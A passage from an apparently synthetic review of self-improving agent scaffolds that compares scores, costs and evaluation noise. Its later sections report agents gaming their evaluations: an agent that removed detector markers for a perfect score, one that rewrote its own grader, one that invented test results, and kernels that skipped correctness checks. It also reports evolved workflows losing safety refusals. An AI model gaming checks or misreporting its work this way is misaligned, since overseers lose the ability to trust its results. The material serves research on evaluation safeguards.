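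The gain of 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the largest in the table, compared with the 30 points that the search achieved with its own model. Much of it comes from the low starting point, as the crude first scaffold seems to have held the newer model back. With that scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which had scored 20.0%, but with the evolved scaffold it scored 9.5 points higher than its predecessor.

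The agent that evolved on Polyglot kept much less of its gain when it was moved to another benchmark or model. Its lead on SWE-bench was 4.5 points, about the size of the noise in such comparisons. With the two Claude models, its lead on Polyglot was just over one point, about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Polyglot results that the improvements generalize across models, but three extra tasks are weak evidence for this. The scaffold may mainly have corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. The best ADAS agents also transferred unevenly.

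The advantage carried over better between programming languages. In one experiment, an agent evolved mainly on Python tasks from Polyglot was slightly better at Python than one evolved on all the languages, and worse at the others. But in languages not used in the search, it still clearly beat both the initial agent and the human-designed Aider.

Biologists call the way one genotype performs in different environments its reaction norm, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* applies the term to agents. Xu's experiment shows that a scaffold's reaction norm can be uneven. The scaffold that GPT-5.6 Sol had evolved by its fifth update averaged 12.5 points more than the original on five benchmarks that the search hadn't used. Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34 to 90. A broad search on this benchmark could return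 tens of millions of characters, and the original scaffold passed them all to the model, which crashed the run. The evolved scaffold shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, where this problem was rarer, the average gain was 1.6 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

### What repeated scoring and held-out tests would cure

Averaging several tests of each agent reduces the noise. In the earlier example, four tests on the same 60 tasks would halve the noise from 6.3 points to about 3.2 and raise h² from 0.38 to about 0.71. An agent that scored 12 points above average would then have an expected true advantage of about 8.6 points instead of 4.6. Retesting only the leading candidates takes fewer tests and corrects the scores that matter most.

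But repeated scoring can't detect an agent that has adapted to the search tasks, because its advantage on those tasks is real and will show up every time. Detecting this adaptation requires a held-out test. When researchers retested evolved contest programs on private tests, some that had improved on the public tests were worse. The held-out tasks must also play no part in choosing the winner. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) therefore divides most of its benchmarks into 300 tasks for the search, 150 for checks along the way and 300 for the final test.

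Even a small held-out set makes the reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the search had not used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. On average, this removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large an error for measuring small improvements. Measuring those would take a few hundred items.

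More accurate scores don't always produce better agents. In Hu and Tang's experiments, raising the number of selection items from 16 to 256 increased the real gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller of two models and 6.4 for the larger, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains on TREC were about the same with 16, 64 or 256 validation items, because scoring each prompt on fewer items let it try many more prompts within the same budget. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't help overall, and on some tasks they rejected too many good changes.

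Neither remedy shows whether the search itself was lucky. A second search may find a different agent, so comparing two methods requires several complete runs of each. Zeng and colleagues estimate how many with a standard formula:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

N is the number of runs per method, Δ is the true difference between the methods, τ is the standard deviation of the final agents' true success rates across searches, and σ is the evaluation noise. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, a new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method. When four methods were run once each, the best one came first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

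Larger differences take fewer runs to confirm. The Darwin Gödel Machine beat the version with a fixed modifier by 10 points on Polyglot. If the combined standard deviation were 5 points, four runs of each version would be enough. The fixed version may vary more or less than this assumes, and self-improvement can make results less predictable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that adding a memory the agent updates from experience increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, although each estimate came from only three runs.

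In a comparison between two fixed agents, only evaluation noise matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

A held-out gain may also come from extra computation, since many evolved agents make several attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) controls for this by giving the original agent the same budget for repeated attempts. Hu and Tang report that it found evolved scaffolds didn't consistently outperform the original agent.

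Much of what a better test of the Darwin Gödel Machine needs already exists. Its SWE-bench search used 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which leaves 300 for a held-out test. Running the first agent and its six descendants in the winning lineage five times each on those 300 tasks would reduce the noise in each score to at most 1.3 points. The results would show which of the six changes brought a real advantage, whether later agents kept it, and whether the lineage's two drops in score were real.

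## What each generation costs in money and time

Testing usually costs far more than writing new variants, so it limits how many variants a search can try and how accurately it can compare them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. At that price, running seven agents five times each on 300 tasks, a total of 10,500 attempts, would cost about $61,000, nearly three times as much as the search that produced the agents.

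### The price of one agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It created 80 new agents, which averages out to about $275 and 4.2 hours per agent. The program worked on two agents at a time, so each one took about 8.4 hours from start to finish.

The cost of scoring an agent depended on how far it got:

| Result | Tasks attempted | Approximate cost |
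|---|---|---|
| Could no longer edit code | 10 | $58 |
| Could still edit code | 60 | $350 |
| Among the best | 200 | $1,170 |

Each of the 80 children attempted 10 tasks, and the 41 that passed each attempted 50 more. Those 2,850 attempts would cost about $16,600, or three-quarters of the total, and the longer tests of the best agents account for part of the rest. The estimate is rough because some agents cost more per task than others. Writing an agent takes one diagnosis by o1 and one editing session, which together probably cost about as much as a few benchmark tasks. Testing in stages saved a lot of money, since running all 80 agents on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

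Scoring an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with the much cheaper o3-mini cost $5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents' code, so writing an agent may have cost more than scoring it.

The comparison versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, without self-editing or without an archive, cost about $10,000 each on SWE-bench. Fewer of their child agents could still edit code, so the program ran fewer tests. The full system beat them, but it spent more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the extra cost. A comparison at equal cost would be fairer, although the gains of the version without self-editing slowed early, so it might not have caught up in a longer run.

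Promptbreeder's use of the model is easier to measure in requests than in money or time. Suppose the program scores all 50 units on 100 questions in every generation, and each question takes two requests. Scoring then takes 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 requests per generation, or 200,000 to 300,000 over a run of 20 to 30 generations. If writing each of the 25 children takes up to four requests, mutation adds at most 100 requests per generation, or 1%.

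The split between writing and scoring agents was more even in *Hyperagents*. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run of 100 iterations used 33 million tokens (short pieces of text) for writing agents and 50.6 million for scoring them on paper review and robot reward design. The scoring estimate may be too low, because it counts 100 papers per agent, but the search also used 100 validation papers to choose parents. It also omits the computing needed to train the simulated robot, up to six times per agent. For some tasks, scoring used fewer tokens than writing. Grading 100 maths solutions took 0.11 million tokens, a third of what it took to write an agent.

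### Improving agents without scoring them

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark scores from the search. Their system, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), runs for ten generations, each with five steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and a summary of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements.
2. The system makes each improvement in a separate copy of the agent.
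3. Simple scripts reject copies that don't compile, can't load their tools or have changed files they shouldn't.
4. The model reads the remaining copies' code, works out which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes a compatible set of them into one new agent.
5. Stricter scripts check the new agent, including a short trial of its main routine. If it passes, it replaces its parent.

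In one generation, one copy of the agent reported whether a command had failed but timed out when the output was long. Another could read long output but didn't report failures. An agent combining the two returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines. All three started from the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to edit the agents and solve the tasks. The two older systems chose agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks. These are averages over three runs, except that the search costs of the older systems come from one run each:

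| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts in search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE scored almost as high as the two older systems on SWE-bench Pro, even though they had used those same tasks to choose their agents. On the other two benchmarks, each of ELITE's three runs beat every run of the older systems. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was a few points behind on SWE-bench Pro and ahead on the other benchmarks. It cost $20, compared with $125 and $90 for the older systems.

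The systems had different budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its limit on task attempts after only about 25 edits, compared with 80 in the original experiment, so a longer run might have done better. The times also depend on how many jobs each system ran in parallel.

ELITE's success may depend on a starting agent with faults that are easy to see in its code. In the first successful generation of one run, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the combined agent scored 81.7%. Each of those six changes helped by itself, but combining them added little, so several may have fixed the same weakness. The rest of the run added only five points.

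ELITE still selects agents, but only by whether they work. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that check this, the average score over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the first agent's 62.7%. Selecting by score can also help. A version that tested all seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best reached 91.7% on that benchmark, but it needed 210 attempts per generation and did worse than ELITE on the other two. It ran only once, so the differences are uncertain.

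Cheaper models have reduced costs even more than ELITE did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $45 run cost less than six cents per task attempt, including the editing, whereas scoring alone cost $5.83 per task in the original. That is about a hundredfold saving, compared with about a third from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's better choice of parents.

### Testing one version per generation

A search can also save money by testing only one agent in each generation. In Xu's system, the agent attempts 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, reads the records and rewrites its own scaffold. The new version replaces the old one as long as it runs, whatever its score. These are the results after five generations:

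| Model | Cost of the search | Held-out score with first scaffold | Held-out score with evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $23 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $42 | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | $290 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three runs | $203–650 | 55.7 | 60.6 |

A search usually took 9 to 14 hours, and rewriting the scaffold accounted for less than 10% of the cost. Xu spent roughly $11,000, about $9,000 of it on testing scaffolds on held-out tasks.

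The low price is risky because the search can't reject a harmful change that still runs. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a rule that shortened long conversations by deleting earlier messages, sometimes including the user's requests. When its runs then became longer, it deleted even more.

The three GPT-5.6 Sol searches processed almost the same amount of text but cost $650, $203 and $624. The difference came from the provider's discount on text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, which lowers the price from $5.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. In the two expensive runs, the evolved scaffolds altered earlier parts of the conversation before every request and lost most of the discount. Two generations later, a descendant of the $650 scaffold had inherited the problem and got the discount on only 29% of its input when tested on the original benchmarks. The instructions for rewriting the scaffold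 didn't mention cost, and the scores didn't depend on it.

### Repeated attempts and other simple methods

The simplest alternative to evolving an agent is to let the original try again. The experiments in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared the two on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five rounds for each method. In one version, the methods could not use the benchmark's tests, and the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests guided the search and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages over three models:

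| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the scaffold to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared scaffold did worse than repeated attempts in both versions. Unlike repeated attempts, a search can recover its cost over many later tasks, as in El and colleagues' break-even calculation, but only if its scaffold helps with new tasks. Here, the search used 45 tasks, plus 10 more to choose the best version, but the average score on the other 34 stayed at 63.2%.

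Xu got much better results on the same benchmark. The evolved scaffolds raised the held-out score from 66.7% to 84.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 50.6% to 63.2% for GLM-5.3. Xu used newer models and gave them new tasks in every generation, which may have discouraged changes that suited only particular tasks, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the difference in results.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that scoring one scaffold costs $1 to $10, depending on the model, and that an original ADAS search costs about $300. When they compared methods on competition mathematics using the small model GPT-4.1-nano, the scaffolds selected by ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling all did worse on the test questions than a simple majority vote.

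Gideoni and colleagues attribute this to noisy scoring. Reducing the noise to half a percentage point would make every evaluation more than 20 times as expensive. They suggest scoring all the scaffolds on a smaller set and retesting only the best 20% on a larger one, which costs about half as much as testing them all on the larger set. With this procedure and a better way of comparing the scores, repeated sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten answers, a method that anyone could have written without a search.

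Simple methods were also competitive outside agent design. In data-science competitions with a 24-hour limit, a method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs beat AIDE, a specialized evolutionary system, in six of ten cases. That method and repeated sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimization problems.

### Using a newer model

A newer model can improve an agent more than a search does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Xu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78% of 100 tasks from the same benchmark with a 49-line scaffold that was little more than a command tool and a loop. The evolved scaffold also scored 78%, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, scored 80%. The task samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

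Ren and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 with mini-swe-agent, a compact hand-written scaffold, on 50 of the tasks. It solved 70% of them before evolution and 78% afterwards. The gain is only four tasks, so it could be luck.

SWE-bench Verified has therefore become a poor test of scaffolds, at least for the strongest models. Its tasks are also public, and Zhang and colleagues warned in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that models had probably seen them in training. A model that has memorized a repair needs less help from its scaffold, so its score may overstate its ability and understate what a better scaffold could add. Xu evolved agents on tasks from SWE-bench Pro instead, as did Ren and colleagues, and both used SWE-bench Verified only to check whether the changes carried over.

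Across Xu's five main benchmarks, the scaffold evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.1 points more than Codex, a professional product designed by humans. That difference is well within the margin of error. Matching Codex for a few hundred dollars is impressive, but someone who can already use it would gain little from repeating the search.

### Whether harder tasks leave more to gain

Defenders of scaffold evolution can reply that these benchmarks are too easy for current models. If a model can solve most tasks with a command tool, a better scaffold can't add much. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tests this explanation with ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. The agent's score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs compared with people.

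The starting point was VISTA, a strong human-designed scaffold for these games, with its memory feature switched off. One agent kept this scaffold fixed. Another could add notes to its memory, and a third could also write new tools and instructions. All had 2,000 actions per game:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
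| Memory, tools and instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools, including one that finds the differences between two screens. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. Scores fell in some games, including one where Terra's dropped from 100 to 74.3, but the average gains were large for both models.

The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. With 12 hours per game, changing the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

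These results support the claim that scaffolds matter more on hard and unfamiliar tasks. They are weaker evidence for inheritance, because each agent adapted its scaffold to one game while playing it, and the experiments didn't test whether the changes helped in other games. Room for improvement can also disappear quickly. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0, so a newer model with a human-designed scaffold has already outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 with the scaffolds it adapted for itself.

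## Documented cases of systems gaming their own evaluation

Reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues call it objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. The term applies whether or not the model that wrote the change to the agent was trying to cheat. A search that builds on high-scoring agents will also build on agents that got their scores this way.

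Several other failures can look similar. Suppose an agent has to repair a shop's invoicing software, and a test program decides whether the repair works:

| Failure | What the agent does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Changes the test program so that it always reports a pass | The invoices are still wrong |
| Overfitting | Uses a method that suits the faults in the search tasks and few others | The score falls on new tasks |
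| Honest error | Misreads the code and writes a repair that doesn't work | The test usually fails |
| Invented tool output | Writes that the tests passed without running them | There is no record of a test run |

An overfitted agent actually solves the search tasks but does worse on new ones, so held-out tasks expose it. They may not expose a reward hack, because an agent that has disabled the test program will also score highly on new tasks if the same program marks them.

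Inventing tool output counts as reward hacking only if it raises the agent's score. It couldn't in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments, because a repair had to pass the benchmark's own tests to be scored as successful.

### The agent that removed the markers

When the record of an agent's work became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why such a short time was expected, but it had not run any tests. Zhang and colleagues set up a side experiment to see whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could fix this.

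The search ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every request to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

The detector relied on special markers, which the agent's code added to the log whenever it really called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification and told them not to change the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, so the agent could edit it.

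Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score, without hacking. Its ancestors first improved the logging so that invented calls were easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting the text of tool calls that never happened. This can keep a false result from misleading the agent later, although it doesn't stop the model from inventing calls.

Agent 114, only two modifications away from the first agent, reached the perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. The second modification removed the markers and recorded each tool call in a different format, so the detector found nothing and gave full marks. A comment in the new code described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers". The change broke an explicit instruction, but it looks like routine tidying, and a reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked could easily have approved it.

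The code doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the detector. The model couldn't see the checking code, but it may have inferred that the markers mattered from the instruction to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the checking code was visible, but they give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

If the program had simply returned its highest-scoring agent, it would have returned agent 114 instead of agent 96.

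### Hidden tests and built-in answers

Hacking was also possible in the main SWE-bench run because o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no stored answers in the agents' code. They also point out that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models, whereas stored answers would not. This argument is stronger for the agent evolved on SWE-bench than for the one evolved on Polyglot, whose gains transferred less well.

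On another benchmark, the same method did produce agents with built-in assumptions about the tasks used in the search. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran the released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SecRepoBench, where an agent must fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project. The result has to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. One evolved agent assumed that every fault was an out-of-bounds read (reading past the end of a block of memory) and arose in the same text-decoding step. Another worked through a fixed series of repairs for out-of-bounds writes.

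These assumptions were right often enough to raise the share of secure solutions from 56.7% to 76.7% on the 30 tasks used in the search. The share did not change on 30 held-out tasks with similar kinds of crash (66.7%) or on 30 with unfamiliar kinds (46.7%).

Yu and colleagues call this a soft form of reward hacking. It is closer to overfitting, because the agents' solutions did pass the tests on the search tasks. But the boundary between the two isn't sharp. An agent that stored the exact answer to every search task would also pass the tests, though its score wouldn't measure its ability to program.

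### Hacks that leave the evaluation code unchanged

AlphaEvolve can't edit the function that scores its programs, but its users still encountered many reward hacks. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment starts with a problem description, a simple program and an evaluation function, and AlphaEvolve evolves the program.

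In one experiment, the evolved program created its own type of list and redefined its length. The evaluation function could then no longer measure length reliably, although nobody had altered the function itself. One participant said that the search was often cheating when it seemed to be doing well. Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

The participants usually closed these loopholes by trial and error. They ran short experiments, looked at the mathematical objects and pictures that the programs produced, corrected the evaluation function and started again. They ran experiments that lasted for days only after this. Some also checked results against a second measure, such as the best score among solutions that broke no rules.

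A language model also examined each experiment before it started and warned about known loopholes. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, it was good at finding the common ones, but new hacks still emerged during evolution. The study relies mainly on interviews and messages, so it doesn't show what proportion of the experiments had this problem. Despite the hacks, the participants found new mathematical results and published several papers.

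Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer had a similar problem in 2025, but the company discovered it only after announcing its results. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers who reran some of the kernels could not reproduce the gains. At least one kernel was slower than the code it was meant to replace. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct results.

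### What happened when the grader was unprotected

AlphaEvolve cannot change its evaluation function. Yu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can edit the program that scores it. They normally run each evaluation in an isolated container without network access and restore the scoring files after every change to the scaffold. For this test, they removed both protections. The agent immediately edited the scoring program, and the run's reported scores were then 100% on every measure.

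A second perfect score is more troubling because Yu and colleagues obtained it with all the protections in place. In this variant, the model that rewrote the scaffold could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any child that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. Solutions to all 30 search tasks were scored as both working and blocking the attack, compared with 46.7% for the original scaffold. But when Yu and colleagues read the winning scaffold's records, they found that its code was not secure.

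They attribute this failure to the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the model was trying to improve on. Even when protected scoring files stop an agent from rewriting the tests, it can still write insecure code that passes them.

### A lineage in which hacking became rarer

Selection for a high score doesn't always make hacking more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent. The research agent improves programs by repeatedly changing them and measuring the results. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of the outer agent's 99 proposed rewrites. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites, and every version of the research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

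While the research agent works on a task, it sees a public score. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The system accepts or rejects a rewrite based on its average private score over all tasks, so a trick that raises only the public score gives it no advantage.

To measure hacking, Srikanth and colleagues used a kind of task that had played no part in the search, writing faster kernels for graphics chips. The agents saw only how much faster each kernel ran by itself than the original code. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured the speed again. A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast by itself, but either lost more than half of that speed-up during training or crashed. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training program and averaged the speeds over three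 runs:

| Research agent | Share counted as hacks | Number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the evidence is not strong. If the 38 results were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Some of the combinations probably share a kernel, so they aren't fully independent. The final agent's advantage over the human-designed one is only three combinations, which could easily be luck.

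The criterion also counts some kernels that involve no cheating, since a kernel may be fast by itself and slow during training only because the conditions differ. A kernel that isn't faster by itself can't count as a hack, so an agent could lower its rate by finding fewer speed-ups. A lower rate is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent cheats less.

Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the fall. One plausible cause is a new instruction in the final agent's prompts that reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score and advises it to prefer solutions that generalize. Another rewrite added a rule meant to keep the agent from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice.

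The final agent also added a small patch that stopped one task's private scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch could also raise the agent's score, because one failure no longer lost the agent the credit for the other cases, so it is weak evidence that the search favoured honest behaviour. It also shows that the agent's code could affect the scoring, and a less welcome change could exploit that access.

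### What the safeguards catch

Each safeguard in these studies catches some problems and misses others:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated containers and restored scoring files | Changes to the tests or the scoring program | Solutions that exploit a flaw in the tests |
| Hidden scoring code | Hacks that require knowing how the scoring works | Hacks that a model finds without that knowledge, such as agent 114's |
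| A private score for selection | Tricks that raise only the public score | Tricks that also work on the private data |
| Held-out tasks | Overfitting | Hacks that work on any task |
| Reading the code and logs | Hacks that a person can recognize | Hacks that look like ordinary edits |
| Measuring the result in use | Gains that disappear in practice | Problems that the new measure ignores |

Held-out tasks exposed the built-in assumptions on SecRepoBench, and Huang and colleagues also used them in Evo-Bench. Held-out tasks would not have exposed agent 114, because the detector, without its markers, would have failed on new tasks too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace an evaluator during the search, which may close a loophole, but the new evaluator can have its own.

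Yu and colleagues added several narrower checks. Their system rejects a child that has lost any of its parent's self-tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to remove the failure. Another check guards against invented evidence. When a model explains why an agent failed, it has to quote the evaluation records, and a program checks that the quotation appears there. If the model fails this check twice, the system ignores the explanation.

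Yu and colleagues also have a language model read each code change and estimate the risk that it helps only on the search tasks. This judge doesn't see the records of failed tasks, because it could use them to justify almost any change. To calibrate it, they designed 11 kinds of overfitting to plant in copies of five real agents. Some are obvious, such as a list of task names, and others are general rules that happen to hold only for the search tasks. They also designed four harmless changes that look suspicious, to see whether the judge would reject good work. A judge that recognizes planted cases may still miss unfamiliar ones, so they use it only as a quick first check before held-out testing.

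### Does selection produce the hacks?

Every hack begins as a proposal from a language model, because selection only chooses among the code that models write. Several of these hacks appeared too quickly for selection to have built them up gradually. Agent 114 needed only two modifications, and the agent with access to the scoring program edited it immediately. Bäuerle and colleagues likewise attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's hacks to the language models that write its mutations.

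The kernel results are harder to interpret. The first research agent had a hacking rate of 55% before any of its own code had evolved, which suggests that the hacks came from the model. But that agent was also running a search, always building on the highest-scoring program so far, so selection could have favoured misleading kernels within each task.

Even if models rarely propose hacks, a long search is likely to find one. If one edit in a hundred contained a hack, a search that made 150 agents would have a 78% chance of producing at least one. Selection then spreads the hack, because agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents and their children inherit it. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's usual rule, an agent that appears to solve 90% of its tasks is about eight times as likely to become a parent as one that actually solves 30%, if neither has children yet.

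Selection also seems to matter more for overfitting than for attacks on the scoring program. A model may propose an assumption about the search tasks that looks reasonable, and selection then spreads it because it happens to be right on those tasks.

Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same search twice, choosing parents by score in one run and at random in the other, and counting the hacks in all new agents, including those the search discards. If hacks were equally common in both runs, they would come mainly from the model's proposals. If they became more common over the generations only in the run that chose parents by score, selection would be responsible for the increase.

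## What happens to safety behaviour that the score ignores

Selection spreads reward hacks because they raise the score. Many safety behaviours have no effect on the score, and some lower it. If an agent can edit its own prompt, and that prompt contains the line "Ask before deleting files", whether its descendants still ask depends largely on what the benchmark measures.

### Kept, drifting or selected away

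A benchmark could fail any agent that deletes a file the user needed. Agents that ask before deleting would then score higher and have more children, so selection would keep the line that tells them to ask, just as it keeps a good editing tool.

Agents score the same with or without the line on a benchmark whose tasks never involve deleting anything. If an edit happens to drop it while shortening the prompt, later agents inherit the shorter prompt. Biologists call this kind of undirected change drift. If each edit had a 3% chance of removing the line and no edit restored it, 17% of lineages would have lost it after six edits and 78% after fifty. But a language model's edits aren't random. A model trained to be careful might put the line back, while one that tends to shorten prompts might remove it early.

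Stopping to ask can also lower an agent's score. Benchmarks usually run without a person present, so an agent that asks may get no reply and leave the task unfinished. If such an agent scores 40% and an otherwise identical agent that never asks scores 45%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule makes the second agent 1.4 times as likely to become a parent, provided neither has children yet. Over many generations, this favours lineages that have lost the safeguard, even if nobody wanted to remove it.

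A trait that doesn't affect the score can still change if it is linked to one that does. Dairy cows bred for high milk yields became less fertile, although breeders didn't intend this. Similarly, a new instruction to finish every task without interruption might raise an agent's score and also stop it from asking, even if its prompt still contains the original line telling it to ask.

### Safeguards in the scaffold and in the weights

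The scaffold includes the line about deleting files and any code that blocks a delete command until the user approves it. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite both, but they can't change the frozen model's own tendencies, such as refusing requests for malicious software.

An agent's behaviour can change even if the model's tendencies stay fixed, because the scaffold determines what the model reads and what happens to its replies. For example, a scaffold can send the model the same question three times and discard any refusals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 embodied tasks, such as household chores, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model.

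Systems that retrain a model's weights can make the model itself more or less likely to carry out harmful requests. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such requests succeeded before and after self-training. The rate rose from 15.6% to 24.1% for one model and fell from 20.1% to 16.0% for another, which used a different training method.

Safeguards can also be placed outside both the scaffold and the weights. Xu warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its own scaffold, and recommends keeping them where the agent can't edit them. In Xu's system, the agent can't change the isolated test environments or the limits on network access. A separate program that blocks every delete command until a person approves it would also work regardless of the agent's prompt.

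### Selection for performance alone

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether a search that rewards only performance makes agents less safe. They used AFlow to evolve a workflow for Qwen2.5-72B over 20 iterations, scoring it on ordinary programming problems. They then asked the first and best workflows to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

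The best workflow, which looked harmless, has the model write three answers, and a final step selects one. In one case, this step selected a complete malicious program over a harmless imitation that only printed text. A preference for detailed answers probably helps with programming problems, but here it favoured the more dangerous answer.

The model's weights hadn't changed, but making three attempts could account for much of the fall in refusals. If the final step always picks an answer over a refusal when it has one, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts were independent, that would happen 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request usually agree more often than independent ones would, so other parts of the workflow may have contributed. When Shao and colleagues instructed the final step to pay attention to safety,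 the refusal rate rose only to 13.1%.

This was one search with one model. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran three searches that ignored safety, each using a different benchmark. They started from the seven hand-designed agents that ADAS also used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds in each of 20 generations, and GPT-4o mini ran them. Afterwards, Rosser and Foerster measured safety as the share of safe responses to harmful questions worded to get around refusals:

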